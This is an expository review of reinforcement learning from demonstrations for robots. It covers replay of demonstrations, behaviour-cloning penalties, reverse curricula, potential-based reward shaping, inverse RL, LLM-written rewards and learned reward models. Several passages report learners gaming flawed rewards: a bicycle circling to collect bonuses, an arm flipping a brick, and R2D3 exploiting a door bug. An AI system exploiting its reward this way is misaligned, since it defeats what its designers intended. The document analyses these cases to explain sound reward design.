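Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, loaded 100 demonstrations into the memory before practice began and kept them there permanently. Their method, DDPGfD, trains two neural networks. The *critic* estimates Q, and the *actor* is the policy π, which chooses actions. For each step drawn from the memory, the critic's loss is

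[ r + γ · Q′(s′, π′(s′)) − Q(s, a) ]²

Here Q′ and π′ are older copies of the two networks, and the algorithm updates these copies only occasionally to keep the target steady. The actor then shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. The loss is the same whether a person or the robot chose the action.

The algorithm draws some steps more often than others. The probability of drawing step i is proportional to p_i^0.3, where

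p_i = δ_i² + λ · |∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

The first term is the square of the critic's last error on that step, so the algorithm samples steps with larger errors more often. The second term is larger when the step would change the actor more. The constant ε gives every step some chance of being sampled, and the bonus ε_D applies only to demonstrations. Because of the exponent, a step with ten times the priority is sampled only about twice as often. Since sampling depends on these priorities, the balance between demonstrations and practice shifts automatically during training.

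The critic also learns from n consecutive steps at a time, adding up their rewards and estimating only the rewards that come after them. This carries a reward back n steps in one update, which is important when the only reward comes at the end of each run.

The four tasks were to insert a peg, a hard drive, a flexible clip and a cable into their sockets. Teachers guided a real robot arm by hand while a simulated arm followed its movements, and each set of 100 demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. In simulation, DDPGfD learned all four tasks from a sparse reward and usually finished an insertion in a quarter to half of the steps the teachers needed. Behaviour cloning from the same demonstrations did poorly on every task.

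In another simulated test, a single demonstration of the clip task was enough, and increasing the number from 50 to 100 helped little. This surprised the researchers because each demonstration contained only one step with a reward. DDPGfD also learned to insert a clip with a real robot arm, though the researchers reported only two runs.

RLPD, which Ball, Smith and colleagues introduced in 2023, mixes the data more simply, drawing half of each training batch from existing recordings and half from new practice. Equal mixing helped only a little when Basiri Azad and Boedecker tested it on their sparse-reward tasks. They explain that most demonstrated steps have a reward of 0, so the critic learns little from drawing them more often until value has spread back from the end of the demonstration. DDPGfD speeds up that spread by using multi-step updates and sampling surprising steps more often,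 which may be why it could learn from a single demonstration.

### Copying first, then penalising departures

A policy cloned from demonstrations can give a robot a better starting point than random movement. But if the robot then practises with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may lose what it copied.

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. They cloned a policy from demonstrations, then trained it further as the actor in an actor-critic method. The critic started untrained, so its early feedback was useless, and the actor lost its copied skills after the first round of training. Training the critic beforehand on recorded data didn't solve the problem.

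Their own method starts with an untrained actor and penalises it throughout training for departing from the demonstrations. The penalty is

Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖², counting only steps where Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i))

The penalty sums the squared distance between the actor's action and the teacher's over the demonstrated steps where the critic rates the teacher's action higher. Without this condition, the penalty would keep pulling the robot back to the teacher's level even after it had found something better.

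They also kept the demonstrations in a replay memory and used *hindsight experience replay*, which stores each run a second time as if the place where it ended had been the goal. A person recorded 100 demonstrations of stacking six blocks in virtual reality, and the researchers used parts of them for the shorter towers. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts:

| Blocks | Reward | Penalty method | Penalty method with resets | Cloning alone | Cloning, then practice | Practice alone |
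|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at the end | 99 | 97 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 3 | at the end | 99 | 89 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | at the end | 1 | 54 | – | – | – |
| 4 | per block | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | per block | 49 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 6 | per block | 4 | 32 | – | – | – |

The first block is already in place, so a three-block tower requires two moves. "With resets" means that some practice runs began partway through a demonstration. Each figure is the median, across training runs, of the best success rate reached. The figures for tall towers are rough because there were only two training runs for the four- and five-block towers and one for six blocks.

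To build the taller towers, the robot needed the penalty as well as the demonstrations in memory, because the penalty made it keep adding blocks. When Nair and colleagues removed the penalty, the robot took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never completed the taller towers. On the four-block task, it added one block and then stopped, because trying to add another might knock over the blocks that were already earning a reward.

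*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) successfully used cloned policies as the starting point for training a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints to move a ball, use a hammer, open a door and turn a pen. The cloned policies themselves usually failed. For example, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail.

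During practice, each update to the policy follows the sum of two terms:

Σ over practice: ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)
\+ w_k · Σ over demonstrations: ∇ log π(a | s)

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. It makes an action more likely if the action's advantage A is positive, meaning that the action did better than the policy's average in that state. The second term makes the teacher's actions more likely, as behaviour cloning does. Its weight w_k shrinks with each training round k, so the demonstrations have less influence as the policy improves. Keeping the demonstrations after the initial cloning is useful because the robot can't learn much from the part that shows how to hit the nail until it can hold the hammer.

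This probably worked better than cloning followed by practice did for Nair and colleagues because the demonstrations stayed in the training. A policy gradient also relies more on the results of the robot's own recent runs and less on an untrained critic, which probably helped.

Rajeswaran and colleagues used 25 demonstrations for each task. The table gives training time in hours of simulated robot experience:

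| Task | Sparse reward with demonstrations | Hand-designed dense reward without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 |
| Hammering | 6.1 | 50 |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 |

With a sparse reward and no demonstrations, the hand learned only the pen task, which took 322 hours. Policies trained with demonstrations also produced more natural movements, and on the ball task they worked better when the ball's size or weight changed.

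The largest saving, on the pen task, is misleading because the 3.3 hours don't include the training needed to produce the demonstrations. People found it hard to turn a pen in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations came from a policy that had already trained for a long time with a dense reward. On the three tasks with human demonstrations, learning was between 3 and 17 times faster.

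### Starting near the goal and working backwards

A robot can also start its practice runs from states in a demonstration. In the 20-choice task, suppose it starts just before the last choice of a successful run and goes left. If it gets the reward, left is correct; otherwise, right is. It then starts one choice earlier and tests that choice the same way, since it already knows how to finish the task after it. Each run settles one choice, so 20 runs settle them all. This avoids the exponential search, as matching the demonstrated states did, but the robot no longer has to recognise those states because it can learn from the reward whether it chose correctly.

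Real tasks need many attempts at each stage. Reverse-forward curriculum learning, which Tao, Shukla and colleagues published in 2024, turns the idea into a training schedule. As *FlashRFCL* describes it, the schedule has these steps:

1. Reset the simulator to a state near the end of a demonstration, and let the robot practise from there.
2. When the robot has succeeded in each of its last few attempts from that state, move the starting point back a few steps.
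3. Repeat until the robot succeeds from the beginning of the demonstration.
4. Practise from other starting positions, favouring those where the robot sometimes succeeds over those where it always fails or nearly always succeeds.

A demonstration can determine where practice starts without changing the learning rule. The robot first practices from the last state in the demonstration, then from earlier and earlier states until it starts from the first. This reverse stage teaches it to succeed along one route. A forward stage then widens the range of situations it can handle, since on a real task the object may be somewhere else next time.

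*FlashRFCL* adapts this schedule to run 1,024 copies of a simulation at once on a graphics card. It moves the starting point back four steps after ten successes. The original method waited until the robot had worked backwards through every demonstration before it began the forward part, so one difficult demonstration could hold up training. *FlashRFCL* begins the forward part as soon as the robot has worked backwards through one demonstration. It also chooses more of the new starting positions close to the demonstrated one, where an early success is more likely. With only 16 copies of the simulation, choosing starting positions evenly made the robot fail completely at stacking cubes.

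The researchers tested *FlashRFCL* on 14 sparse-reward tasks, including inserting a peg and having a humanoid robot put an apple in a bowl. With one demonstration per task, it reached an average success rate close to 100% within an hour. RLPD did much worse with a single demonstration, even after the researchers rebuilt it to use the same fast simulation.

But good starting positions weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers kept the same schedule but switched the learning algorithm to PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, it failed completely. PPO discards its experience after each update, whereas the algorithms that worked keep theirs in a replay memory, which may matter when successes are rare.

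Nair and colleagues used a simpler version, starting some practice runs from randomly chosen points in the demonstrations. This raised the success rate on the six-block tower from 4% to 32%, but lowered it on the three-block tower from 99% to 89%. Starting partway through gives the robot more practice at the later stages and less at the beginning, and they found that it also made the critic's estimates too high. The method seems worthwhile only when the robot would otherwise get stuck before the end.

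### Actions, resets and sloppy teachers

The methods differ in what kind of demonstration they can use and where they can run:

| Use of the demonstration | Needs action labels? | Needs a resettable simulator? | Tolerates sloppy demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in action values | Yes | No | Yes, if some runs reach the reward |
| Mixing into replay memory | Yes | No | Yes, if some runs reach the reward |
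| Copying and penalising departures | Yes | No | Only if the penalty fades or switches off |
| Starting from demonstrated states | No | Yes | Yes, if the states lead to the goal |

Only the last method can work without the teacher's actions. *FlashRFCL* performed almost as well without them. A teacher can therefore demonstrate a task by controlling the position of the robot's gripper, even if the robot learns to do it by controlling its individual joints. But the method still needs every detail required to recreate a situation in the simulator, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. An ordinary video of a person doing the task doesn't directly provide these.

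The need for resets is a bigger restriction. A simulator can put a block in mid-air between a robot's fingers thousands of times a minute, but a person can't do that with a real robot. *FlashRFCL* therefore trains only in simulation, and its policies would have to transfer to a real robot afterwards. If a simulator is available, a designer can also vary the starting states without any demonstration.

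Learners tolerate slow demonstrations much better than unsuccessful ones. In Smart and Kaelbling's corridor, a demonstration that weaved but reached the end was useful, whereas one that stopped halfway would have left the value table as blank as the robot's own failures did. Smart argues that even arbitrarily bad demonstrations can, in theory, lead to optimal behaviour, but they can help the robot get its first reward sooner only if some of them reach it.

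Hindsight experience replay relaxes the need for successful demonstrations, because it can treat wherever a run ended as the goal. When Nair and colleagues taught a robot to slide a puck to a target, only 7 of their 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the robot learned about twice as fast as without demonstrations. For block stacking, however, they discarded more than half of their recordings because the teacher had knocked over the tower when letting go of a block.

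## How does showing a robot what to do differ from designing its reward?

A reward defines the robot's goal, and a demonstration shows one way to reach it. How well a person steers the corridor robot affects only how long the robot takes to find the best policy, not which policy is best. Adding a bonus to the reward is riskier because the policy that collects the most reward may no longer be the one the designer wanted.

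Demonstrating a task also requires different knowledge from designing a reward for it. Rajeswaran and colleagues could write a sparse reward for turning a pen with a simulated hand, even though people found the movement hard to demonstrate. By contrast, most adults can tie a shoelace in seconds, but few could write a formula that gives a half-tied lace a sensible score.

If the reward is right, a poor demonstration mostly delays a robot that practises, as with the driver who weaved. A poor reward can do more damage as the learner improves, since a better learner is more likely to find the flaw. In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded a simulated arm for raising the underside of a Lego brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Demonstrations don't always prevent this kind of problem. R2D3 exploited a bug to hold a door open even though people had shown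 it the intended way.

### A bonus for moving closer

Suppose a robot on a straight track starts 5 steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). To help the robot, a designer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away.

Going straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15. Stepping back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, because half of those steps bring the robot closer. The robot earns even more by delaying its arrival until step 99. If it takes 47 steps away from the goal and 52 steps closer, it earns 52 + 10 = 62.

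A bigger reward for reaching the goal doesn't solve the problem. If the goal is worth 100, going straight earns 105 and dawdling earns 152. Discounting doesn't necessarily solve it either. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, going straight is worth about 14.5, and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem while training a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a distant goal. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A bicycle going in a circle heads towards the goal about half the time, so it kept collecting the reward. They eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward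 transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the track, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, a step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns −4 − (−5) = 1, and the step back earns −5 − (−4) = −1. The loop now earns nothing:

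| Plan | Goal reward only | With 1 per step closer | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Back and forth, then the goal on step 99 | 10 | 62 | 15 |

A slow route still scores the same as a direct one, as it did before the bonus. Without discounting, the original reward is 10 whenever the robot arrives, and the new bonus doesn't change how routes rank. A designer who cares about speed has to build that into the original reward, for instance by subtracting points for each step.

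The reason this works for any potential is that the bonuses cancel. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_n, its discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a long discounted run, the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so a better policy stays better by the same margin. Klassen points out that this also preserves nearly optimal policies, which matters because learners rarely find the exact optimum.

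When γ = 1, the first term doesn't fade, so the theorem also requires that every policy eventually end its run and that the final state have a potential of 0. Otherwise, a robot that ran out of time one step short of the goal would keep a bonus of 4 for getting close.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, a designer can safely change the reward only by adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Any other change can make a worse policy optimal. They trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that aren't potential-based.

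The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change the best policy for the reward the designer wrote, but that reward may not capture what the designer meant. If the original reward increases with the height of a brick's underside, flipping the brick remains the best policy whatever potential is used for shaping.

### Finding a useful potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including one that assigns random numbers and one that rises as the robot moves away from the goal. A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find.

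The ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function, which gives the total reward the robot can get from each state by acting perfectly. With this potential, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and any worse action has a negative value, so the robot can judge each action from the next reward alone. But a designer who had this function would already have solved the task.

In practice, designers approximate the value of each state. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated a square's value as minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. When the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they needed a different estimate that also counted the flags it had already picked up.

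Straight-line distance is a good estimate on an open grid, but not when a wall blocks the way. Suppose the goal is 5 steps away through the wall, and the way round takes 15 steps, the first 4 of which lead away from the goal. With a potential based on straight-line distance, the robot loses 4 points before it gains any. The detour is still the best policy, but a robot that explores by making small random changes may spend a long time pressed against the wall. Measuring distance along the detour would fix this, but the designer would have to know the detour, which is what a demonstration would show.

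Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a potential amounts to a first guess at the values. In the proof, one Q-learner receives the potential-based bonus. A second receives no bonus but starts with the same table, except that the potential Φ(s) is added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both make identical changes to their tables, and under the usual rules for choosing actions, one is as likely as the other to choose any given action next. Wiewiora warns that if the guess is too low, the learner may need exponential time to reach the goal even once. If it is too high, and actions always have the same results, the time is only polynomial in the number of states and actions.

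Smart and Kaelbling's example drives also put values in the robot's table before practice, so a demonstration and a shaped reward can have much the same effect. They differ in how they guide the robot on its first visit to a state. A potential raises the value of every action in that state equally, so the robot still has to try left and right to find out which leads somewhere better, whereas an example drive raises only the value of the action the driver took. With a perfect potential, the robot could tell which action was better after one try, so the difference would be small in a task with two actions. It would be larger for a hand with 24 joints, where most movements are useless and the robot has to try a good one before any reward can confirm it.

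### Turning demonstrations into rewards

A designer who can't write a good bonus can try to compute one from demonstrations. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, did this by paying the learner for resembling a demonstrator. They trained a classifier to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a state and action came from the learner instead of the demonstration. The learner's reward becomes

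r′ = r − λ log D(s, a)

where r is the task's own sparse reward and λ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the classifier confidently attributes to the learner, with D = 0.9, earns about 0.1λ. One that looks like the demonstrator's, with D = 0.1, earns 2.3λ. The classifier keeps training as the learner changes, so the bonus changes too.

They tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, most of them with a single, deliberately mediocre demonstration. In one task, a two-legged walker earned a sparse reward of 1 for each unit of distance it moved forward. The demonstration scored 1,701 by the simulator's usual measure, and the learner reached 7,687. A standard algorithm reached 6,717 with the simulator's full dense reward but failed to make progress with the sparse one. Two other methods that used the demonstration tended to settle at its level or below. One of these was DDPGfD,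 which stores demonstrations as experience. This doesn't change the best policy under the reward, but DDPGfD didn't find that policy. Shaping the reward with a potential also leaves the best policy unchanged without guaranteeing that the learner finds it.

This bonus doesn't have the potential-based form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is also positive at every step, which could lead a robot to prolong its run. That does no harm if the robot is supposed to keep walking, but it could recreate the back-and-forth problem in a robot that should put down a cup and stop.

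Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, kept the theorem's protection by using demonstrations to learn a potential. They trained a value function on an expert's runs and used it as Φ. If it were perfect, the learner would only have to look one step ahead. If its values were wrong by ε, looking one step ahead could leave the learner worse than the best policy by an amount of order

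γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99ε, because a small mistake repeats at every step. Looking k steps ahead reduces it to order γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ), or about 9.5ε for 10 steps and 1.5ε for 50. A larger k therefore makes the learner rely less on the teacher's judgement and more on rewards it collects itself.

In simulated tests, the learner learned very little on the harder continuous tasks when it looked only one step ahead, because the demonstrations for those tasks covered only a small part of what could happen. It had to look ahead by 20% to 30% of the length of a run to do well, which was still easier than learning from the whole run.

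Both papers used demonstrations from programs that had learned from a reward, and for Kang and colleagues this was the same dense reward they later withheld from the learner. The practice is still common. In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) used 30 demonstrations to help teach a simulated robot to open a drawer. They recorded these from a policy trained on a hand-designed dense reward, then made the task sparse by removing the part of the reward for approaching the drawer. Such experiments show that demonstrations can replace a dense reward during learning, but not that they save the work of designing one, since someone had to design one to get the demonstrations.

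### Inferring the reward itself

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the whole reward, instead of adding a bonus to one that a designer wrote. The learner usually can't tell which of many possible rewards the teacher had in mind, but Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it may not have to. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has listed, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane or has hit another car:

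R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights w. For any policy, it can estimate the discounted total of each feature, and the policy's expected reward is the sum of those totals, weighted by w. If the weight vector has length at most 1, any policy whose vector of totals lies within a distance ε of the teacher's has an expected reward within ε of the teacher's, whatever the weights are. By finding such a policy, the learner can do about as well as the teacher without knowing what the teacher was trying to achieve.

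A reward inferred from demonstrations lets the robot judge situations the teacher never entered, which a list of copied actions doesn't. Abbeel, Coates and Ng used apprenticeship learning to fly a helicopter through flips, rolls and loops, which are hard to describe in a formula.

Someone still has to choose the features, though, and the guarantee covers only those. If the teacher slows down near schools but nobody listed schools as a feature, the learner can match every feature total and still speed past a school. With this method, the reward designer only has to list what might matter, and the demonstrations show how much each feature matters.

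### What people do with a reward button

A person can also give rewards while the robot practises, instead of writing a formula for them. Thomaz (2006) tested this in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* with a computer game in which players taught a character called Sophie to bake a cake. Players used a sliding bar to give positive or negative rewards and could attach a reward to a particular object, such as a bowl.

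A reinforcement learner treats a reward as feedback on what it has just done, but many of the players used rewards differently. When they rewarded an object, it was rarely the last one Sophie had dealt with, and 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf. Sophie had achieved nothing with the empty bowl or tray, so Thomaz interpreted these rewards as hints about what to do next. Ordinary Q-learning would credit them to Sophie's previous action, which might have been turning away from the shelf.

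Thomaz then let players click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, in addition to giving rewards. Sophie learned better with this guidance, both from an expert who followed a strict protocol and from ordinary players. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing one. Players then gave more guidance when it had many options and less when it had few.

These players wanted to propose actions but couldn't do so through rewards. Most of them also gave far more positive rewards than negative ones, which carries the same risk as the bonus on the track. A learner can keep gaining reward by going in circles whenever the rewards along the loop add up to more than zero.

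Experts have trouble designing rewards too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues watched reinforcement learning practitioners design a reward for a simple simulated creature that had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The practitioners typically scored each situation by how good it seemed. This can fail because a learner maximises its total reward over time. If the creature gets even a small reward for not being thirsty, its best policy may be to stay by the water and never look for food.

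Booth and colleagues found that the practitioners also adjusted their rewards until their learner did well, which could overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. The same reward could then fail with another learner. A reward tuned this way helps a particular learner train, but it may no longer describe the task.

### Rewards written by language models

The strongest argument for designing rewards is that a computer can now do much of the trial and error. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator. The model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each one and returns the results to the model, which then writes improved versions. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot body, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by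 human experts on 83% of the tasks. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to balance on a yoga ball, then transferred the policy to a real robot.

Neither system needs anyone to demonstrate the task, which is an advantage when the robot has a body that people can't easily control, but both still need human input. Eureka needs a separate measure of success, written by a person, to identify which of its rewards worked. It also relies on a simulator to train many policies from scratch and on access to the source code to get the position of every object, neither of which is available in a real kitchen.

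An automatic search for rewards could also repeat the mistake that Booth and colleagues observed, since it keeps whichever reward works best with one learner. This matters less if the aim is only one good policy, because the success measure can still reject a policy that exploits its reward, although a flaw in the success measure itself would go undetected.

### Rewards learned from video

On real robots, researchers increasingly use reward models, neural networks that score how well the robot is doing from its camera images. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models such as VLAC (2025) and Robometer (2026) learn mainly from expert demonstrations. They measure progress by an image's position in the recording, so an image halfway through a successful run counts as half finished. Others,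 such as GVL and TOPReward, skip this training and ask a general vision-language model to estimate progress, but their scores tend to be noisy.

A reward model trained mostly on successful attempts may not detect failure. Wu and colleagues tested this by playing successful demonstrations backwards. A good reward model should lower its score as the robot undoes its work. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks, Robometer scored 0.77 out of 1 for following progress forwards but only 0.15 on the reversed recordings, even after further training on those tasks. Demonstrations contain little information about what happens when things go wrong, so a reward model trained on them has the same weakness.

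Their own model, eVTA₀, learns from a robot's practice runs, including failed ones. The only label is whether each run succeeded. The model's target is 1 or 0 for the last image in a run, depending on whether the run succeeded, and its own estimate one step later for any earlier image. The outcome therefore spreads backwards through the run, much as value does in Q-learning, until the model can estimate the chance of success from any point. On the reversed MetaWorld recordings it scored 0.44, which is better than Robometer but far from perfect.

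Rewarding the robot with this probability at every step would recreate the problem on the track. A robot that hovered over the bowl for 100 steps with a 90% chance of success would collect a total reward of 90. Wu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting 1 from the probability, so the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for each step it hovers, and the penalties stop when it finishes. This isn't a potential-based bonus either, and in a task where failure ends the run, a robot with little chance of success could avoid further penalties by failing quickly.

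They compared rewards by using each one to train the same vision-language-action model for 6,400 practice runs. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, success rates changed as follows:

| Reward | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 |
| Handcrafted | +2.2 |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 |
| Robometer | −13.8 |

With 500 test runs per policy, the two small changes could easily be due to chance. The training settings also list only one random seed, so the larger changes need repeating. On a real arm, two rounds of practice with eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 20 to 26 percentage points on two tasks, picking a carrot off a moving conveyor and stacking one shuttlecock on another.

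The "demonstration-free" in the title describes the reward model, not the robot. Before practice began, the simulated policy had trained on 40 demonstrations, one for each task, and the real arm had trained on 20 for the carrot and 60 for the shuttlecock. Wu and colleagues chose this starting point partly because it gave the simulated policy some success on every task.

The reward model also depends on that success. For the LIBERO tasks, it learned from 1,600 practice runs by another policy with the same kind of training, and 890 of them succeeded. Some failed runs also get partial credit, but this is calculated from how closely they resemble a successful run. If every run had failed, each final image would have had a target of 0, and the model would have learned to predict 0 everywhere. The robot would then have received the same penalty at every step, whatever it did.

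## How much does a starting policy learned from demonstrations matter on real robots?

Every run on a real robot takes time and wears out the hardware, so researchers often get the first successes by having the robot copy demonstrations before it practises. The copied behaviour is its starting policy.

A good starting policy also lets the robot learn more from each practice run. If 40% of runs succeed, the outcome of one run gives about 0.97 bits of information, close to the 1 bit from a fair coin toss. If 1% succeed, it gives about 0.08 bits, and the robot needs 100 runs on average to get its first success.

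### From copying to practice

A vision-language-action model usually learns in stages. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The company started with a vision-language model already trained on images and text. It added a smaller network that outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second, then trained the combined model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. After this *pretraining*, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.

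Many robot models are trained only to copy demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a blog post about the same model, explains why that isn't enough. Copying can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. A small mistake, such as slightly misplacing the gripper, puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake.

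The company's method for the practice stage is called RECAP. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each run a success or a failure. Every step costs the robot 1 point, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. In a run that succeeds, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. A second network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. RECAP then calculates each action's advantage:

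A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 600 more steps to finish making an espresso. If the prediction is 500 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If the prediction is still 580, the advantage is −50 − 580 + 600 = −30.

RECAP keeps the bad actions. It labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and trains the model to reproduce all the actions with their labels as an extra input. When the robot works by itself, it always receives the positive label. By Bayes' rule, this changes the probability of an action a to

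new π(a) = old π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

The "old" policy is the mixture of all the behaviour in the data, including demonstrations, practice runs and corrections. If 10% of that data used a certain grasp, and the grasp was labelled positive 90% of the time, compared with 50% for all actions, the new policy should use it 18% of the time. If a grasp never appears in the data, the new policy should never use it. In principle, RECAP can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the robot or a person has already produced. A person can add missing behaviour by taking over during a run, and RECAP labels all these corrections positive.

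On the espresso task, practice and corrections more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks the robot made per hour. Physical Intelligence reports a final success rate of over 90%, and the robot once made drinks for 13 hours straight. These results show how much practice and corrections can add to demonstrations, but every version of the model had learned from demonstrations, so we can't tell how much the demonstrations contributed.

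### Practising without a copied policy

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses demonstrations without first training a policy to copy them. Its policy network starts untrained, except for the component that processes images.

For each task, the researchers steered the robot for around five minutes to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and used these to train a classifier that supplies the reward. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and stored them in a memory that supplies half of every training batch, as in RLPD. While the robot practised, a person watched and took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or was about to make a mistake. The researchers added these corrections to the same memory. The person stepped in often at first and less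 as the robot improved.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test runs on each of 12 tasks and subtasks, including inserting a memory card and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for fitting a timing belt over pulleys, which took 6 hours. Policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7% success, although for most tasks they had the same number of demonstrations as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections.

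Luo and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL with less human help on three tasks:

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot learned none of the three tasks. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, which is mostly one quick movement, and for the Jenga task, where nobody could usefully correct a whip in mid-swing. The robot learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and 75 minutes of practice. The dashboard task requires two arms to keep adjusting to each other, and even 200 demonstrations did not help without corrections.

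The researchers conclude that demonstrations and corrections are both crucial, but they didn't test corrections alone. A correction is a short demonstration that starts from a situation the robot got itself into. A person who can take over at any time can also steer the robot to its first success, so corrections might have made the initial 20 to 30 demonstrations unnecessary. The table therefore shows that the robot needed some human steering, but not that it needed steering before practice began.

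The same study also tested cloned starting policies, which didn't clearly help. Three other methods each started with 200 demonstrations. IBRL, which combines a cloned policy with one learned from reward, averaged 57% success across the three tasks. Residual RL, which learns adjustments to a cloned policy, averaged 32%, and the method Rajeswaran and colleagues used for their simulated hand averaged 33%. HIL-SERL without corrections averaged 49% with the same number of demonstrations. The cloned policies were poor, succeeding in only 12% to 46% of runs, and Luo and colleagues argue that methods that rely on such a policy inherit its weaknesses.

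### Small edits to a large model

A pretrained vision-language-action model usually provides a better starting policy than a small network trained on 200 demonstrations, but it's too large to retrain quickly while a robot practises. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore froze a Physical Intelligence model and trained a much smaller policy to edit its movements.

They first fine-tuned the large model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. They also trained an add-on to compress the model's internal description of the scene into one short vector, the "RL token" of the title. The small policy receives this vector, the positions of the robot's joints or gripper, and the sequence of movements that the large model proposes for the next fifth of a second. It outputs its own sequence, and training minimises

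−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the state, a is the small policy's sequence, ã is the large model's proposal and Q is a critic's estimate of future reward. The second term penalises the small policy for departing from the proposal. If raising one motor command by a unit would raise the critic's estimate by g, the best compromise is to move that command g/(2β) away from the proposal. If an untrained critic gives nearly the same estimate for every action, g is close to 0 and the robot does roughly what the large model proposes. As the critic learns which changes help, the robot's actions depart further from the proposal.

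The penalty that Nair and colleagues used for stacking blocks applied only in situations from the recorded demonstrations. The large model can make a proposal in any situation the robot reaches, so the anchor applies there too, although the proposal may be bad. When a person takes over, their movements replace the proposal in the training data.

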